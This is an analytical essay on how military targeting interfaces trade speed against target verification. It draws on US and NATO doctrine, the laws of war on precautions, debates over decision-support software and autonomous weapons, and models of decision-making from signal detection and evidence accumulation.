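# Speed and Target Verification in the Design of Military Control Interfaces

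## How a proposed target becomes a decision on a screen

In military use, a human-machine interface is the set of displays, alerts, controls and approval steps through which a person supervises or directs a weapon or a targeting system. Examples include a radar console in a missile battery and the web page on which a staff officer approves a list of buildings to bomb. *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Puscas, 2022), a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, identifies two functions that matter for human control. Operators use the interface to monitor a system, and to deactivate or override it when it fails to perform as expected.

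Many of the people who decide on an attack see the target only as a coloured symbol, a video feed, an outline on a satellite image or a row in a table. They often need the engagement (the attack, from the decision to fire to the weapon's effect) to happen fast. They also have to carry out target verification, which means checking, before and during an attack, that the person or object may lawfully be attacked. The laws of war require attackers to take feasible precautions, meaning the checks and safeguards practicable in the circumstances. What is practicable depends partly on what a person can find on the screen in the time available.

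### A planned strike on a building

The fullest public account of a planned strike is the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), which divides targeting into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of which weapons would work, the commander's decision, execution, and assessment. NATO also uses a six-phase cycle, according to Digital Watch's *The human-machine relationship* (2018), a report of a UN meeting. Such doctrine sets out what staffs should do, but a headquarters in a hurry may do less.

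Suppose analysts think a building is an enemy headquarters. They nominate it as a target, which commits the command only to more work, and open an electronic target folder. The folder is a set of web pages and links that holds the intelligence, planning and legal information about the building. The analysts are better placed than anyone later in the process to see where each piece of information came from, how old it is and who last checked it.

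Intelligence agencies may then vet the target to check whether the building is what the analysts believe it to be. Vetting is optional, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reserve it for targets with a high risk of mischaracterization or a possible civilian use, because vetting everything would take attention away from the risky cases. An agency's doubts do not bind the commander. Every candidate, vetted or not, goes through validation, in which a board checks the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement. The board's approval puts the building on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if some ways of attacking it are off limits.

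Hospitals, schools and other protected sites are on a separate no-strike list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), since replaced by a newer edition, required staff to check each target against the latest version of that list before an attack. If the enemy took over a school, analysts added a second database record with a "hostile" code and left the original school record in place. A display that drew on only one of those records would show the site as a school or as hostile, but not both.

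The next step, the collateral damage estimate, is the most mathematical. An analyst uses the chosen weapon's effects radius to draw a hazard area around the target. If no civilian object lies inside, the estimate is "low" and the analysis stops. Otherwise, the analyst moves up to the next of five levels, with more refined data and tighter restrictions on the weapon and its fuse. At the first three levels, the radius marks the distance beyond which an unprotected person standing in the open has less than a 10 per cent chance of serious wounds. At the fifth, the analyst estimates casualties using population-density tables.

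The radius includes an allowance for inaccuracy. Analysts combine the delivery error (CE90, the circle around the aimpoint in which 90 per cent of weapons land) with the target location error (TLE90, the equivalent for the coordinates):

TE90 = √(CE90² + TLE90²)

With a delivery error of 6 metres and a location error of 8, for example, the combined error is 10 metres. But this arithmetic does not test whether the building is a headquarters. The method's first step is to check whether anyone has established positive identification, the US term for reasonable certainty that a target is a legitimate military one. The 2015 revision reworded this step to make clear that identification is not mainly the estimate analyst's job. Yet according to a footnote in the same instruction, based on operational feedback, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentifying the target. The Joint Chiefs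 of Staff give no data for this, so it is informed testimony rather than a measurement. If it is right, the step that gives a commander the most numbers addresses the causes of only a minority of incidents.

The estimate also leaves out pedestrians and passing cars, unless someone can predict their presence with reasonable certainty. It doesn't account for weapon malfunctions or secondary explosions, such as a fuel tank blowing up. The imagery used for the estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 with a waiver where intelligence shows no sign of change. According to a footnote, this limit doesn't set a standard for refreshing the intelligence database, so an estimate can combine a recent photograph with an old judgement about who uses the building.

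Until 2018, Pentagon doctrine also included a casualty cut-off that worked partly as a hard stop, a step that blocks an engagement until someone has done a stated check. If the casualty estimate exceeded the cut-off set for the operation, the strike went up for higher review, in some cases to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The Pentagon then removed the cut-off from its doctrine. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued in Defense Daily that setting such a number forces people to discuss how many civilian deaths are acceptable. The Pentagon maintained that its estimation process is rigorous. Both could be true, since a careful estimate does not require anyone to stop and discuss it.

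Military lawyers advise on targets, and commanders decide. A lawyer who works from the folder and the estimate without asking for the underlying reports inherits any mistakes in them. The commander is even further removed from those reports, because staff condense each folder into a target brief, rank the targets in a draft list, and present the plan in a briefing. The commander then approves, rejects or changes the list. Doctrine therefore already has commanders approve targets in batches, and software can reduce that approval to one click that sends forces against many targets at once.

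*Targeting* (Van Hoofstat, 2017), a set of practitioner's slides, shows how little information can remain after condensing. Its sample card for a headquarters gives a target number, a collateral damage level of 5, the figures "D:250, N:12" (apparently expected casualties by day and by night), a type of bomb, the desired effect and the instruction to attack only at night. The card lists the intelligence only as two abbreviations, for human sources and intercepted signals, with no dates. A commander can work out from the card why the attack should happen at night, but not how anyone knows that the building is a headquarters.

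Aircrew receive the order with an aimpoint, a coded set of three-dimensional coordinates. During execution, they and their controllers should confirm the earlier decisions, and may change or cancel the attack. They should also keep watching until the weapon strikes for anything that alters the decision, although their ability to act after release depends on whether the weapon can still be steered. Afterwards, staff make a first assessment to confirm that the weapon hit and estimate the damage. Whether to attack again is normally a later decision.

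### When the target moves

Planners can study a building at length because it doesn't move. US regional commands keep target databases for their contingency plans, so a building's file may be years old when a war starts, and even a new target can get days of work. A vehicle carrying a missile launcher may be exposed for only a few minutes as it moves between hiding places. For such targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff compress the work into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

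Positive identification should result from the "fix" step, when operators focus their sensors on the object to confirm what and where it is. Validation, the legal checks and the collateral damage estimate come at the "target" step, which according to the doctrine can take a long time because it has so many requirements. The same general standards of diligence apply as for a planned strike, but the staff may know less about the target when they act. One aircraft with both sensors and weapons can complete all the steps, and coordination and approval then take much less time.

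A controller on the ground or the aircrew may then make the collateral estimate themselves. This "field" estimate is usually a spoken judgement over the radio. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that creates the opportunity for increased risk, and want a certified analyst somewhere in the approval chain. The crew can see live video, but usually has to ask somebody else for the no-strike list, the folder and the history of the neighbourhood.

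### An air-defence engagement

Air defenders have even less time, because it depends on the speed of the incoming aircraft or missile. An aircraft flying at 900 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres a minute. If a crew first sees it 60 kilometres away, they have four minutes before it is overhead, and they must launch well before that. A missile travelling at one kilometre a second covers those 60 kilometres in one minute.

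A US Army air-defence manual hosted by The Black Vault describes a sequence of detecting, classifying and identifying an aircraft, assessing the threat, directing the engagement and assessing the result. In a battery of Patriot, the American ground-based missile system, the radar first produces a track, a moving symbol with a position, speed and height, which the software then helps to classify. A US Army manual, in a copy from 2016, lists six possible labels: friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. The console in course slides from MIT OpenCourseWare (2004) has three colours: green for friendly, amber for unknown and red for hostile. Colour alone would not distinguish a friend the system had confirmed from one it had assumed on such a console.

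To find out more, the crew can send an identification query, a coded radio signal to which a friendly aircraft's transponder should reply automatically. A correct encrypted reply is strong evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because its transponder may be broken, switched off or loaded with the wrong codes, and a civilian aircraft has no military codes. A warship's crew may also warn the aircraft by radio, which works only if the pilot is listening on that frequency and realises that the warning is meant for him.

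The MIT OpenCourseWare slides describe a crew in which a tactical control officer identifies the track and decides whether to engage, and an assistant fires the missile. The engage button and the override are directly in front of the operator. The US Army's *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations* explains that the software determines which tracks are hostile and threatening and in what order to engage them. Depending on the mode, it then either holds fire until the operator gives the command or engages automatically unless the operator overrides it.

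### Decision support and autonomous weapons

The two modes are different levels of automation, or how much of a task the machine does. A machine may show data, recommend an action, act unless a person vetoes it, or act alone. One mode is a decision-support system and the other an autonomous weapon, a distinction that recurs in current policy debates. A decision-support system is software that gathers data and proposes targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. The US military's Maven Smart System is a prominent example. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It need not contain any AI, and some classifications include landmines.

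Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, place autonomous weapons only in the execution phase and decision-support systems in several phases. They add that a false identification by an autonomous weapon can kill directly, while one by decision-support software does harm only if people act on it. Puscas writes that a system that detects a target but leaves the decision to a human operator is not itself autonomous, although some of its functions may be.

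Review time is the time a person has to examine one proposed target before deciding. With a few seconds per target and no view of the evidence, a person can do little except agree, and Blanchard and Bruun warn of users who become passive approvers. This error is usually called automation bias, which means following a machine's output, or relying on the absence of output, when available evidence shows the machine is wrong. People also make the opposite error, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a machine's output that is right. An interface that reduced automation bias by making operators distrust everything would not be an improvement.

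### The case for speed

Militaries have good reasons to want fast decisions. An air-defence crew that waits for certainty may let a missile through, and the people below are often civilians. A moving target can escape and may then attack someone. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give the examples of a vessel carrying weapons of mass destruction towards the force and a newly located enemy leader. Soldiers under fire need help at once. The 2015 collateral damage instruction let them shoot back when fired on from a no-strike site, without waiting for anyone to amend a list. It also told commanders not to use the collateral damage estimate as the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target.

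Delay can also make verification worse. Information about a moving target goes out of date, and if the sensors lose track of it, the staff probably have to repeat the fix and perhaps start again from the search. Attacking a vehicle just after someone identifies it may be safer for bystanders than attacking it an hour later.

Whether speed weakens verification depends on how a force gains it. Much of the doctrine's advice is to agree beforehand on what counts as an urgent target, rehearse, and settle who may give approval. Accepting a thinner target file or a spoken estimate, unlike these preparations, removes a check. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge this when they tell commanders to weigh the threat against the risk of friendly fire and collateral damage. They expect more tolerance for civilian risk in a major war against such weapons than in a limited operation.

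### What the designer chooses

Better design might buy speed and accuracy together. In COTS Journal's *Patriot™ air and missile defense system upgrading to gamer-style interface*, Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, claims that its own testing of a redesigned display showed faster reactions and less potential for error. A manufacturer's word is thin evidence, but the claim is plausible, since some of the time on a cluttered console goes on finding things. Other changes save time by removing something that an operator would have used to catch a mistake. To tell which is which, one has to look at particular choices:

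- The default option, meaning what happens if the operator does nothing. Patriot's two modes have opposite defaults.
- The order of information. A person may see the machine's recommendation before the evidence or after it, and signs of civilian use may come on the first page or the fifth.
- Whether the age of the data is visible. A map symbol can look the same whether someone checked it this morning or last year.
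- Confidence scores, the figures or words that tell a user how sure the software is. "90 per cent" helps only if the user knows what the software is 90 per cent sure of, and how often it has been right at that level.
- Batch approval, which lets one action authorise many attacks and so makes it hard to say how long anyone looked at each.
- Alerts: how many there are, how urgent they look, and whether the system stays silent when it has no information. An operator may read that silence as reassurance.
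- Hard stops, as against warnings that a user can dismiss. They cost time on every engagement, including the ones where nothing is wrong.
- Abort controls: who can stop an attack, how many steps it takes, and until what moment before impact it still works.

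## What the laws of war require an attacker to check

The duty to verify targets comes from Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Under Article 57(2)(a)(i), those who plan or decide upon an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective, that it is neither civilian nor specially protected, and that no other rule in the Protocol prohibits attacking it. The law does not list what a targeting screen must display, so whoever designs or buys one has to work out what a person needs to carry out this duty.

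The international lawyer Aurel Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems*, recounts that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed flexible wording for the rule so that countries could make it more precise for their own forces. The delegates disagreed about whom the rule would bind. Switzerland and Austria thought only higher levels of command could realistically carry it out. Under the British military manual, the duty applies to anyone with discretion over how to carry out an attack, from commanders-in-chief to a single soldier who opens fire on his own initiative. Sari considers this the dominant view today. On that view, an operator who can only approve or reject a proposed target probably has enough discretion to share the duty.

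### Doubt, cancellation and custom

An attacker who is unsure must also presume that a person (Article 50(1)) or an object (Article 52(3)) is civilian. Article 57(2)(b) adds a duty to cancel or suspend an attack. According to Sari, the drafters gave the people who launch an attack their own obligations because earlier observations may turn out to be partly wrong and the situation may have changed since the planning. An abort button alone does not meet this need, because whoever holds it must also receive the new information in time.

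The United States and Israel have not joined the Protocol, but they are still subject to customary law, the rules that general state practice has made binding. Sari follows the ICRC's study of customary law in treating the verification duty as custom. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, thinks that the duty is probably custom and that it applies in civil wars as well as wars between states.

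The clearest guide to how the United States and Israel treat doubt about a target is the standard each sets for its own forces. The Pentagon's law of war manual requires an honest, good-faith belief that the target is lawful. It prohibits attacking on speculation or solely because a man is of military age. Israel's Supreme Court, in its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, required the army to have well-based information before treating a civilian as taking part in hostilities, and called the army's burden heavy. A designer could not express either standard as a required percentage of certainty.

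Other countries require different levels of certainty. Under the ICRC's commentary on the Protocol, planners should seek more information even if their doubt is slight. Many lawyers reject this as unrealistic because intelligence in war is rarely complete. The United Kingdom gives a possible target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is "substantial". Norway allows an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. Sari agrees with scholars who think that no fixed threshold can be right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage at stake and the harm that a mistake would do. The national differences are awkward for allies who share software, because a Norwegian and a French officer could look at the same score of 60 per cent and properly reach different decisions.

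Positive identification, the US and NATO standard of reasonable certainty, does not settle whether a target is lawful. Merel Ekelhof, whom Sari cites, points out that staff may formally establish it from a single intelligence source that does not show whether the object is a lawful target. An interface can therefore show a green tick beside "positive identification" that is correct under the procedure, even though no one has checked whether the target is lawful.

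### What counts as feasible

When they ratified the Protocol, several states recorded that they understood "feasible" to mean practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances of the time, both humanitarian and military. Under New Zealand's manual, commanders are to consider what reconnaissance is available, how complete and reliable their existing information is, and how much risk their forces would run to get more. An earlier draft of the Protocol said that planners "shall ensure" correct identification, but the British delegation objected that nobody could promise that. The duty concerns effort rather than outcome, so whether a strike hits civilians or soldiers does not by itself prove whether the attacker complied.

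Wolf treats a precaution as feasible if its humanitarian benefit, mainly the civilians it saves, outweighs its military disadvantages, which can be lost time, extra staff, risk to troops or missed targets. Suppose a check delays an attack but halves the number of people on a target list by mistake. If two in every ten are wrongly listed, the check removes ten wrong names from a list of 100. If only one in 100 is wrongly listed, it removes one wrong name from every 200, so the same delay is harder to justify.

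However, an army can cite military burden only to limit the precautions it must take, not to justify deliberately attacking civilians. Wolf adds that if a method has an extremely high error rate and human reviewers do not correct the errors, the whole method may be indiscriminate and therefore unlawful, whatever it saves.

### When the attacker sets the pace

Wolf counts review time among the burdens, since the same staff can process fewer targets if they spend longer on each. This raises an awkward question about haste that an army has brought on itself. Suppose software proposes 480 targets a day to two reviewers, who split the list and work eight hours each. They have two minutes per target. That limit results from the army's choice of software and staffing, not from enemy action.

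The two minutes arguably still count as a circumstance of the time. The reviewers can only do what is practicable at their desks, and the law allows for competing demands on an army's scarce resources. Hitting many targets at once may also have military value, because it gives the enemy less chance to disperse. Sari accepts that a human check is not required if it slows the process so much that the military advantage is essentially lost.

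By contrast, Wolf extends the duty to the choice of method, so a commander who picks a fast method over a slower, more accurate one must justify that choice too. The committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international prosecutor also held that a commander must set up an effective system for gathering intelligence. If the duty covers the system, a commander can't fully excuse inadequate checks by pointing to the system's speed.

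This second argument seems stronger, at least against the command. The reviewer may have done everything feasible in two minutes while the officers who set the quota did not. Those officers would need to show what they would have lost by waiting, which is much harder for an office building that will still be there tomorrow than for an incoming missile. An interface could help by requiring someone to enter the reason for urgency and recording how long each review took.

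Dorsey (2025) argues in *Proportionality under Pressure* that speed and scale weaken the human judgement needed to catch errors by decision-support systems. In her view, people tend to treat these errors as harmless because they see the systems as mere tools and expect a human to catch them. Her main concern is proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage. Her argument concerns how commanders think; she does not measure how often they err.

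### Four elements of a check

Sari breaks verification into four elements. The attacker first gathers information about the target and its surroundings, then assesses how reliable that information is. The third element, legal characterization, is the judgement that the target is a military objective and that nothing else in the Protocol protects it. The fourth, individuation, is confirming that the person or object about to be hit is the one assessed in the earlier steps.

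The treaty text expressly includes only legal characterization. Sari derives the others from the ordinary meaning of "verify", the drafting history and military practice, and they are hard to dispute, since nobody can verify a target without evidence or without knowing which target it is. The US manual puts a review of the information's accuracy and reliability first among its feasible precautions. The Danish manual calls for several types of intelligence, preferably independent of each other.

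All four concern a particular target. An attacker who knows that rocket launchers are military objectives still has to check whether the shape on the screen is a launcher or a lorry. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept a bare assertion that enemy forces might have been inside the walls.

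A building that analysts recorded as an army headquarters eight years ago may no longer be a military objective. In a similar example from the British manual, a headquarters stops being a military objective once its formation deploys elsewhere, so staff must keep reviewing their target lists. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, an attacker must still verify a target that is on an approved list. The table applies Sari's elements to the building, with facts invented for illustration.

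| Element | What the screen must show or ask | Facts that would help satisfy it | Facts that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Which sources staff consulted, the date of each, and which available sources nobody has opened | Recent imagery, recent intercepts and a fresh search of the no-strike list | Only the original entry, although newer imagery was a click away |
| Reliability assessment | Who last confirmed the military use, when, and from what evidence | Two independent reports from this month | Three recent reports that all copy the old entry |
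| Legal characterization | What present use makes the building a military objective, and whether it has special protection | Good evidence that a headquarters staff works there now | The unit has left, or a clinic has moved in |
| Individuation | The verified building's outline and coordinates beside the aimpoint and any live view | The aimpoint and the live view both match the verified building | A new wall divides the site and the aimpoint is on the wrong side |

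Staff who find a fact in the last column may need to gather more information before deciding. The case is dangerous because three of the four rows can look fine when the target is wrong. The imagery may be recent, the earlier analyst may have been excellent, and the bomb may be heading for exactly the building in the file, but none of that shows who uses the building now. A "last updated" date won't reveal the problem if someone updated only the photograph, so the screen needs a separate date for the last evidence of military use.

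The law requires such evidence to be sufficiently current but sets no fixed age limit. How recent it must be presumably differs between a missile silo and an office block. A fixed limit, such as six months, would be a policy choice. That would usefully force someone to check again, but evidence within the limit could still be out of date, since a building can change hands in a week.

The check also continues after approval. Under NATO doctrine, headquarters validates the target as the file describes it, possibly days or weeks before the attack. Positive identification then confirms that the object about to be attacked is the one in the file. An aircrew that sees only coordinates can confirm that it has the right building but can't notice if the file is wrong about it. The crew would need to see at least the stated military use and its date to recognise that a playground at the site contradicts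 the file.

### What changes when software proposes the target

Wolf traces the same duty through the use of decision-support software. Staff first decide which classes of people or objects are lawful targets, such as members of an armed group. They then choose a method and a set of features for sorting individuals into that class. The software proposes a classification, and a person confirms it. If nobody knows where the target is, staff must also identify and locate them, again choosing a method and features. Wolf argues that the duty covers every stage, because sloppy identification can undo careful legal work. The attackers who bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 had mistaken it for another building.

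Most of these decisions come before a reviewer opens the screen. To check a proposal, the reviewer needs to know which class the software is applying, which features produced the match, what score it requires, and how it found the location. The software may correctly identify a man as a fighter but mistake someone else entering a house for him.

The features are often proxies, which correlate with being a target but don't make someone a target. A uniform is a strong proxy in a conventional war, while changing phones often is a weak one. Software may combine many weak proxies into a score. In one of Wolf's hypothetical examples, nine features together give a 90 per cent probability that someone is a target, but a tenth feature that points the other way reduces it to 0.1 per cent. If a screen listed only the nine incriminating features, its operator would not see the one that makes the person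 very unlikely to be a target.

Someone also has to set the score at which a person is treated as a target. Suppose 99 per cent of people who match the profile completely are real targets, but only half of all real targets match completely. Accepting a 90 per cent match would find more of the remaining targets but also wrongly include more civilians. Wolf leaves this balance to the commander, who answers for it and should therefore be able to see the cut-off and its known consequences.

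The phrase "false positive rate" needs care on any such display because it can mean two things. Wolf defines it as the share of non-targets whom the method wrongly labels as targets, but some of his examples use it for the share of the target list that is wrong. Suppose a population of one million includes 20,000 fighters, and software finds half of them and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. It flags 10,000 fighters and 9,800 civilians. The false positive rate is 1 per cent by the first definition and nearly 50 per cent by the second, which is the one a reviewer needs.

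Reviewers can catch these errors in two ways. One is a plausibility test, in which they look at the proposal and some of its data and judge whether it seems right. Wolf doubts that anyone could retrace a complex classification in the time available, and says that the test's value depends on time, training, working hours and how understandable the system is. The other is to check information that the machine has not used. Wolf's example is the reported practice of checking only that a person proposed by Israel's Lavender system was male. The accuracy of those reports is disputed, but the example shows that a real extra check can still be very limited, since this one would catch the machine's mistakes about women but hardly any of its mistakes about men.

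### Whether better tools raise the standard

If the duty depends on what is practicable, better equipment ought to increase it. The committee on the Yugoslavia bombing said that commanders must direct their forces to use available technical means to identify targets. Kimberley Trapp, cited by Sari, goes further and argues that states have a duty to develop information-gathering capabilities in line with their resources. Wolf's method gives a similar result, because a tool that makes a check easier removes a reason for skipping it. If software can compare a target with the current no-strike list in a second, skipping that check seems hard to excuse.

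One good objection is that an army's drone may be busy protecting troops elsewhere, and the law lets commanders take such demands into account. Another is that an extra check takes time even with good tools, and will reject some genuine targets. Critics of an early draft complained in 1971 that it put too heavy a burden on commanders who did not have enough intelligence about a target to be certain of its character. A rule that required every sensor for every target would have the same fault, and might give governments a reason not to buy the sensors.

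These objections limit the claim to cases where a better tool is actually available and the burden of using it is small compared with the harm it could prevent. In those cases, the tool still raises the standard an attacker must meet. Software that checks targets faster makes more checking feasible, but software that only finds targets faster lengthens the queue without improving anyone's knowledge of any one target. Dorsey, who focuses on the risks, accepts that decision-support tools can sometimes help prevent violations.

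The principle also applies to the choice between people and machines. Sari concludes that, other things being equal, the duty requires human operators to be involved when they can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can. By the same reasoning, a commander with a demonstrably more accurate machine would need a reason to ignore it.

### Directive 3000.09 and weapons reviews

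The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09. Sari, writing in August 2026 or later, cites the January 2023 edition. That edition distinguishes autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once switched on, from semi-autonomous ones, which are meant to attack only targets or groups of targets that an operator has picked.

Software that only proposes targets fits neither definition, because it doesn't engage anything. A missile that someone then fires at the proposed target may well be semi-autonomous. That definition depends on an operator having selected the target, but it doesn't distinguish between selecting it after an hour's study and selecting it with one click on a list.

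A similar boundary affects legal reviews under Article 36 of the Protocol, which concerns new weapons, means and methods of warfare. Australia's guide to such reviews defines a weapon as a device designed or intended to cause death, injury or damage. Military doctrine generally counts the equipment directly necessary for a weapon to work as part of the weapon system. Sari says this can include sensors, computers and controls. A missile battery's firing console would seem to qualify. Targeting software at a headquarters is harder to classify because it has no physical effect until a person acts on its advice. Sari distinguishes decision-support systems from autonomous weapons for this reason, but notes that Mustafa Can Sati takes a different view in a 2026 doctoral thesis.

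A force that decides no weapons review is necessary must still verify its targets. For software that sorts people by proxy features, the first precaution on Wolf's list is to establish the error rate. Without that rate, a commander cannot tell whether the method distinguishes fighters from civilians well enough, or how much a further check would help. This is a strong legal reason to test the software before use, even if the force does not call the test a weapons review.

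### Autonomous weapons and the UN talks

With an autonomous weapon, much of the checking moves to the screen where operators set it up. Sari's simplest example is the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles over an area looking for enemy radars. Operators decide before launch which radar signals count as hostile and how close a match must be. The weapon then detects a signal, compares it with its library and, if they match, dives on the source. It breaks off if the radar goes silent. People complete the legal characterization before launch, but the other three elements happen wholly or partly in flight.

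The ICRC holds that only people may make the legal judgements. Since nobody intervenes after activation, people must make these judgements beforehand for every strike that could happen in the area and period of operation. Sari objects that there is no specific target to verify at that point. He concludes that a machine may perform all four elements if it is reliable enough and the military benefit outweighs any likely humanitarian harm. His point about timing is persuasive, but his conclusion depends on reliability that someone would have to demonstrate for each system and setting. The limits the ICRC demands on target types, area and duration partly answer his objection. Judging radars as a category comes close to judging each target in a small area with no civilian radars, but not where rocket launchers are mixed in with lorries.

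Proportionality is even harder to assess, because nobody can weigh the harm of a strike before knowing what the weapon will hit. Sari describes three options. The weapon can send its sensor data to a person, which is slow, make the assessment itself, which present systems are not sophisticated enough to do, or call off the attack whenever it detects a risk to civilians, which would make it much less useful.

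States have discussed such weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). The GGE on LAWS's December draft, *Rolling text* (2025), described them as systems that can identify, select and engage a target without human intervention. The June 2026 draft, which Sari analyses, keeps those three functions. A weapon still meets the definition if people fix only a category of targets in advance, but not if they determine the specific target or group of targets.

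Some delegations see a loophole, because a system might fall outside the definition if a person simply approves its proposals without checking them. Sari would define selection more broadly and look at how person and machine actually divide the tasks. Under either approach, the definition excludes software that only proposes targets.

The June draft requires that weapons inside the definition be used in accordance with the laws of war and under human judgement and control. This judgement and control must be at a level that suits the context, but need not be constant or direct. Operators must work within a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses legal obligations, and responsibility cannot pass to the machine. Several delegations called the language on judgement and control too vague. Sari agrees that it does not indicate which parts of verification a system may perform, so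 it would give a designer little guidance on which steps to leave to a person.

According to a UN transcript, the group's chair reported that the group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The agreed text was not yet public when AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) appeared two days later. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) reports that the convention's review conference in November gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be legally binding. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate a treaty. The month before, 163 states had called for one in a UN General Assembly committee. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries at the conference wanted binding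 rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. The convention's consensus rule lets a single state block a new measure.

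## How speed and accuracy trade against each other in theory

An attacker has to do what is practicable to check a target, so it matters how many more mistakes people make when they have less time. Psychologists have two standard models for this question. Signal detection theory describes choices on uncertain evidence, and evidence accumulation models add the time a choice takes. Both grew out of simple laboratory tasks, such as judging which way a cloud of dots is moving. An officer's task in reading an intelligence file is more complicated, but the models are still a reasonable guide to which quantities matter and the direction of each one's effect.

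### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose an operator must decide whether a radar track is an enemy aircraft. If it is, attacking is a hit and holding fire is a miss. If it isn't, attacking is a false alarm and holding fire is a correct rejection. As Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) explain in *Beyond detection rate*, the theory places all the evidence on one scale. Real targets tend to score higher than other objects, but the two ranges overlap. The operator sets a threshold on the scale and attacks whatever scores above it.

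Two numbers describe such an operator. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the average target and the average non-target, in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold. Researchers calculate both from observed choices, and *How honey bees make fast and accurate decisions* applies the same formulas to bees:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

H is the hit rate, the share of real targets attacked. F is the false alarm rate, the share of non-targets attacked. The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A c of zero is neutral, and a higher c means more caution.

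A hypothetical crew that attacks 84 per cent of real targets and 16 per cent of everything else has a sensitivity (d′) of 2 and a criterion (c) of 0. A second crew that attacks 50 per cent of real targets and 2.3 per cent of everything else also has a d′ of 2, but a c of 1. The two are equally good at telling targets from non-targets, but the second is more cautious. With sensitivity fixed, a crew can reduce misses only by accepting more false alarms.

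Skinner and Giesbrecht therefore warn against judging performance by the detection rate alone. If the only reported result from a trial of a new console were that crews hit more targets, readers could not tell whether the display had improved the crews' discrimination or made them readier to fire.

The base rate, meaning the share of objects that really are targets, matters as much as skill. If 100 of 1,000 tracks are hostile, the first crew attacks 84 enemies and about 144 others, so 63 per cent of its attacks are mistakes. The cautious crew attacks 50 enemies and about 21 others, for an error rate of just under 30 per cent. If half the tracks were hostile, only 16 per cent of the first crew's attacks would be mistakes, with no change in its skill or caution. A crew that trained on exercises with many enemy aircraft may therefore have a threshold much too low for airspace where most aircraft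 are airliners.

To find the best threshold, one has to put values on the outcomes. Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015), in *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, give the expected value of a threshold as:

EV = α·h·P(hit) + α·m·P(miss) + (1 − α)·a·P(false alarm) + (1 − α)·j·P(correct rejection)

Here α is the base rate, and h, m, a and j are the values of a hit, a miss, a false alarm and a correct rejection. The chances of a hit and a miss apply to real targets, and the other two chances to non-targets. It follows that the operator should attack when p, the probability that this particular object is a real target, satisfies:

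p > (j − a) / [(j − a) + (h − m)]

If attacking the wrong object is nine times as bad as letting a real target go, the operator should attack only when more than 90 per cent sure. This is close to the legal view that the certainty required depends on the stakes. But the calculation works with any values, including zero for a civilian's death, so the law has to constrain which values are used.

Software also has a threshold. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) apply signal detection to a weapon that classifies objects and involves a person in each engagement. They note that the designers' values may differ from the operator's, which could make the software more or less cautious than the operator would be.

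### What extra time buys

Signal detection takes the evidence as given. In an accumulation model, the evidence arrives gradually and the person decides when to stop. Nguyen, Josić and Kilpatrick (2018), in *Optimizing sequential decisions in the drift-diffusion model*, set out the best-known version:

dy = g dt + √(2D) dW

The variable y is the weight of evidence so far, a scaled logarithm of the odds that the object is a target. The drift g is +1 for a target and −1 for a non-target, t is time, D measures how noisy the evidence is, and W is random fluctuation. The person decides "target" when y reaches a threshold θ and "not a target" when it reaches −θ. For someone who starts with no opinion:

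Accuracy = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ/D))

Mean decision time = θ × (1 − e^(−θ/D)) / (1 + e^(−θ/D))

With D set to 1 and time in arbitrary units, the formulas give these results:

| Threshold θ | Correct choices | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.46 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.52 |
| 3 | 95% | 2.72 |
| 4 | 98% | 3.86 |

A lower threshold makes choices faster but less accurate. Raising the threshold has diminishing returns. Going from 1 to 2 removes about 15 mistakes per 100 choices, while going from 3 to 4 removes only about three and adds slightly more time than going from 1 to 2.

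Orders to hurry and improvements to a display affect different parts of this model. According to *Motivation by reward jointly improves speed and accuracy*, telling people to favour speed or accuracy can move the threshold, while an easier task changes how fast they take in evidence. In the equations above, halving the noise D gives the same accuracy in half the time, so if decluttering a console reduces noise, it should in theory let operators decide faster without making more errors.

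Nguyen and colleagues also give a formula for the rate of correct decisions, which is accuracy divided by the sum of the decision time and the pause before the next case. As the pause shrinks towards zero, so does the best threshold, and the best policy is then to guess at once, because wrong decisions carry no penalty in the formula. A headquarters that judged its reviewers by correct approvals per day would give them the same incentive to guess.

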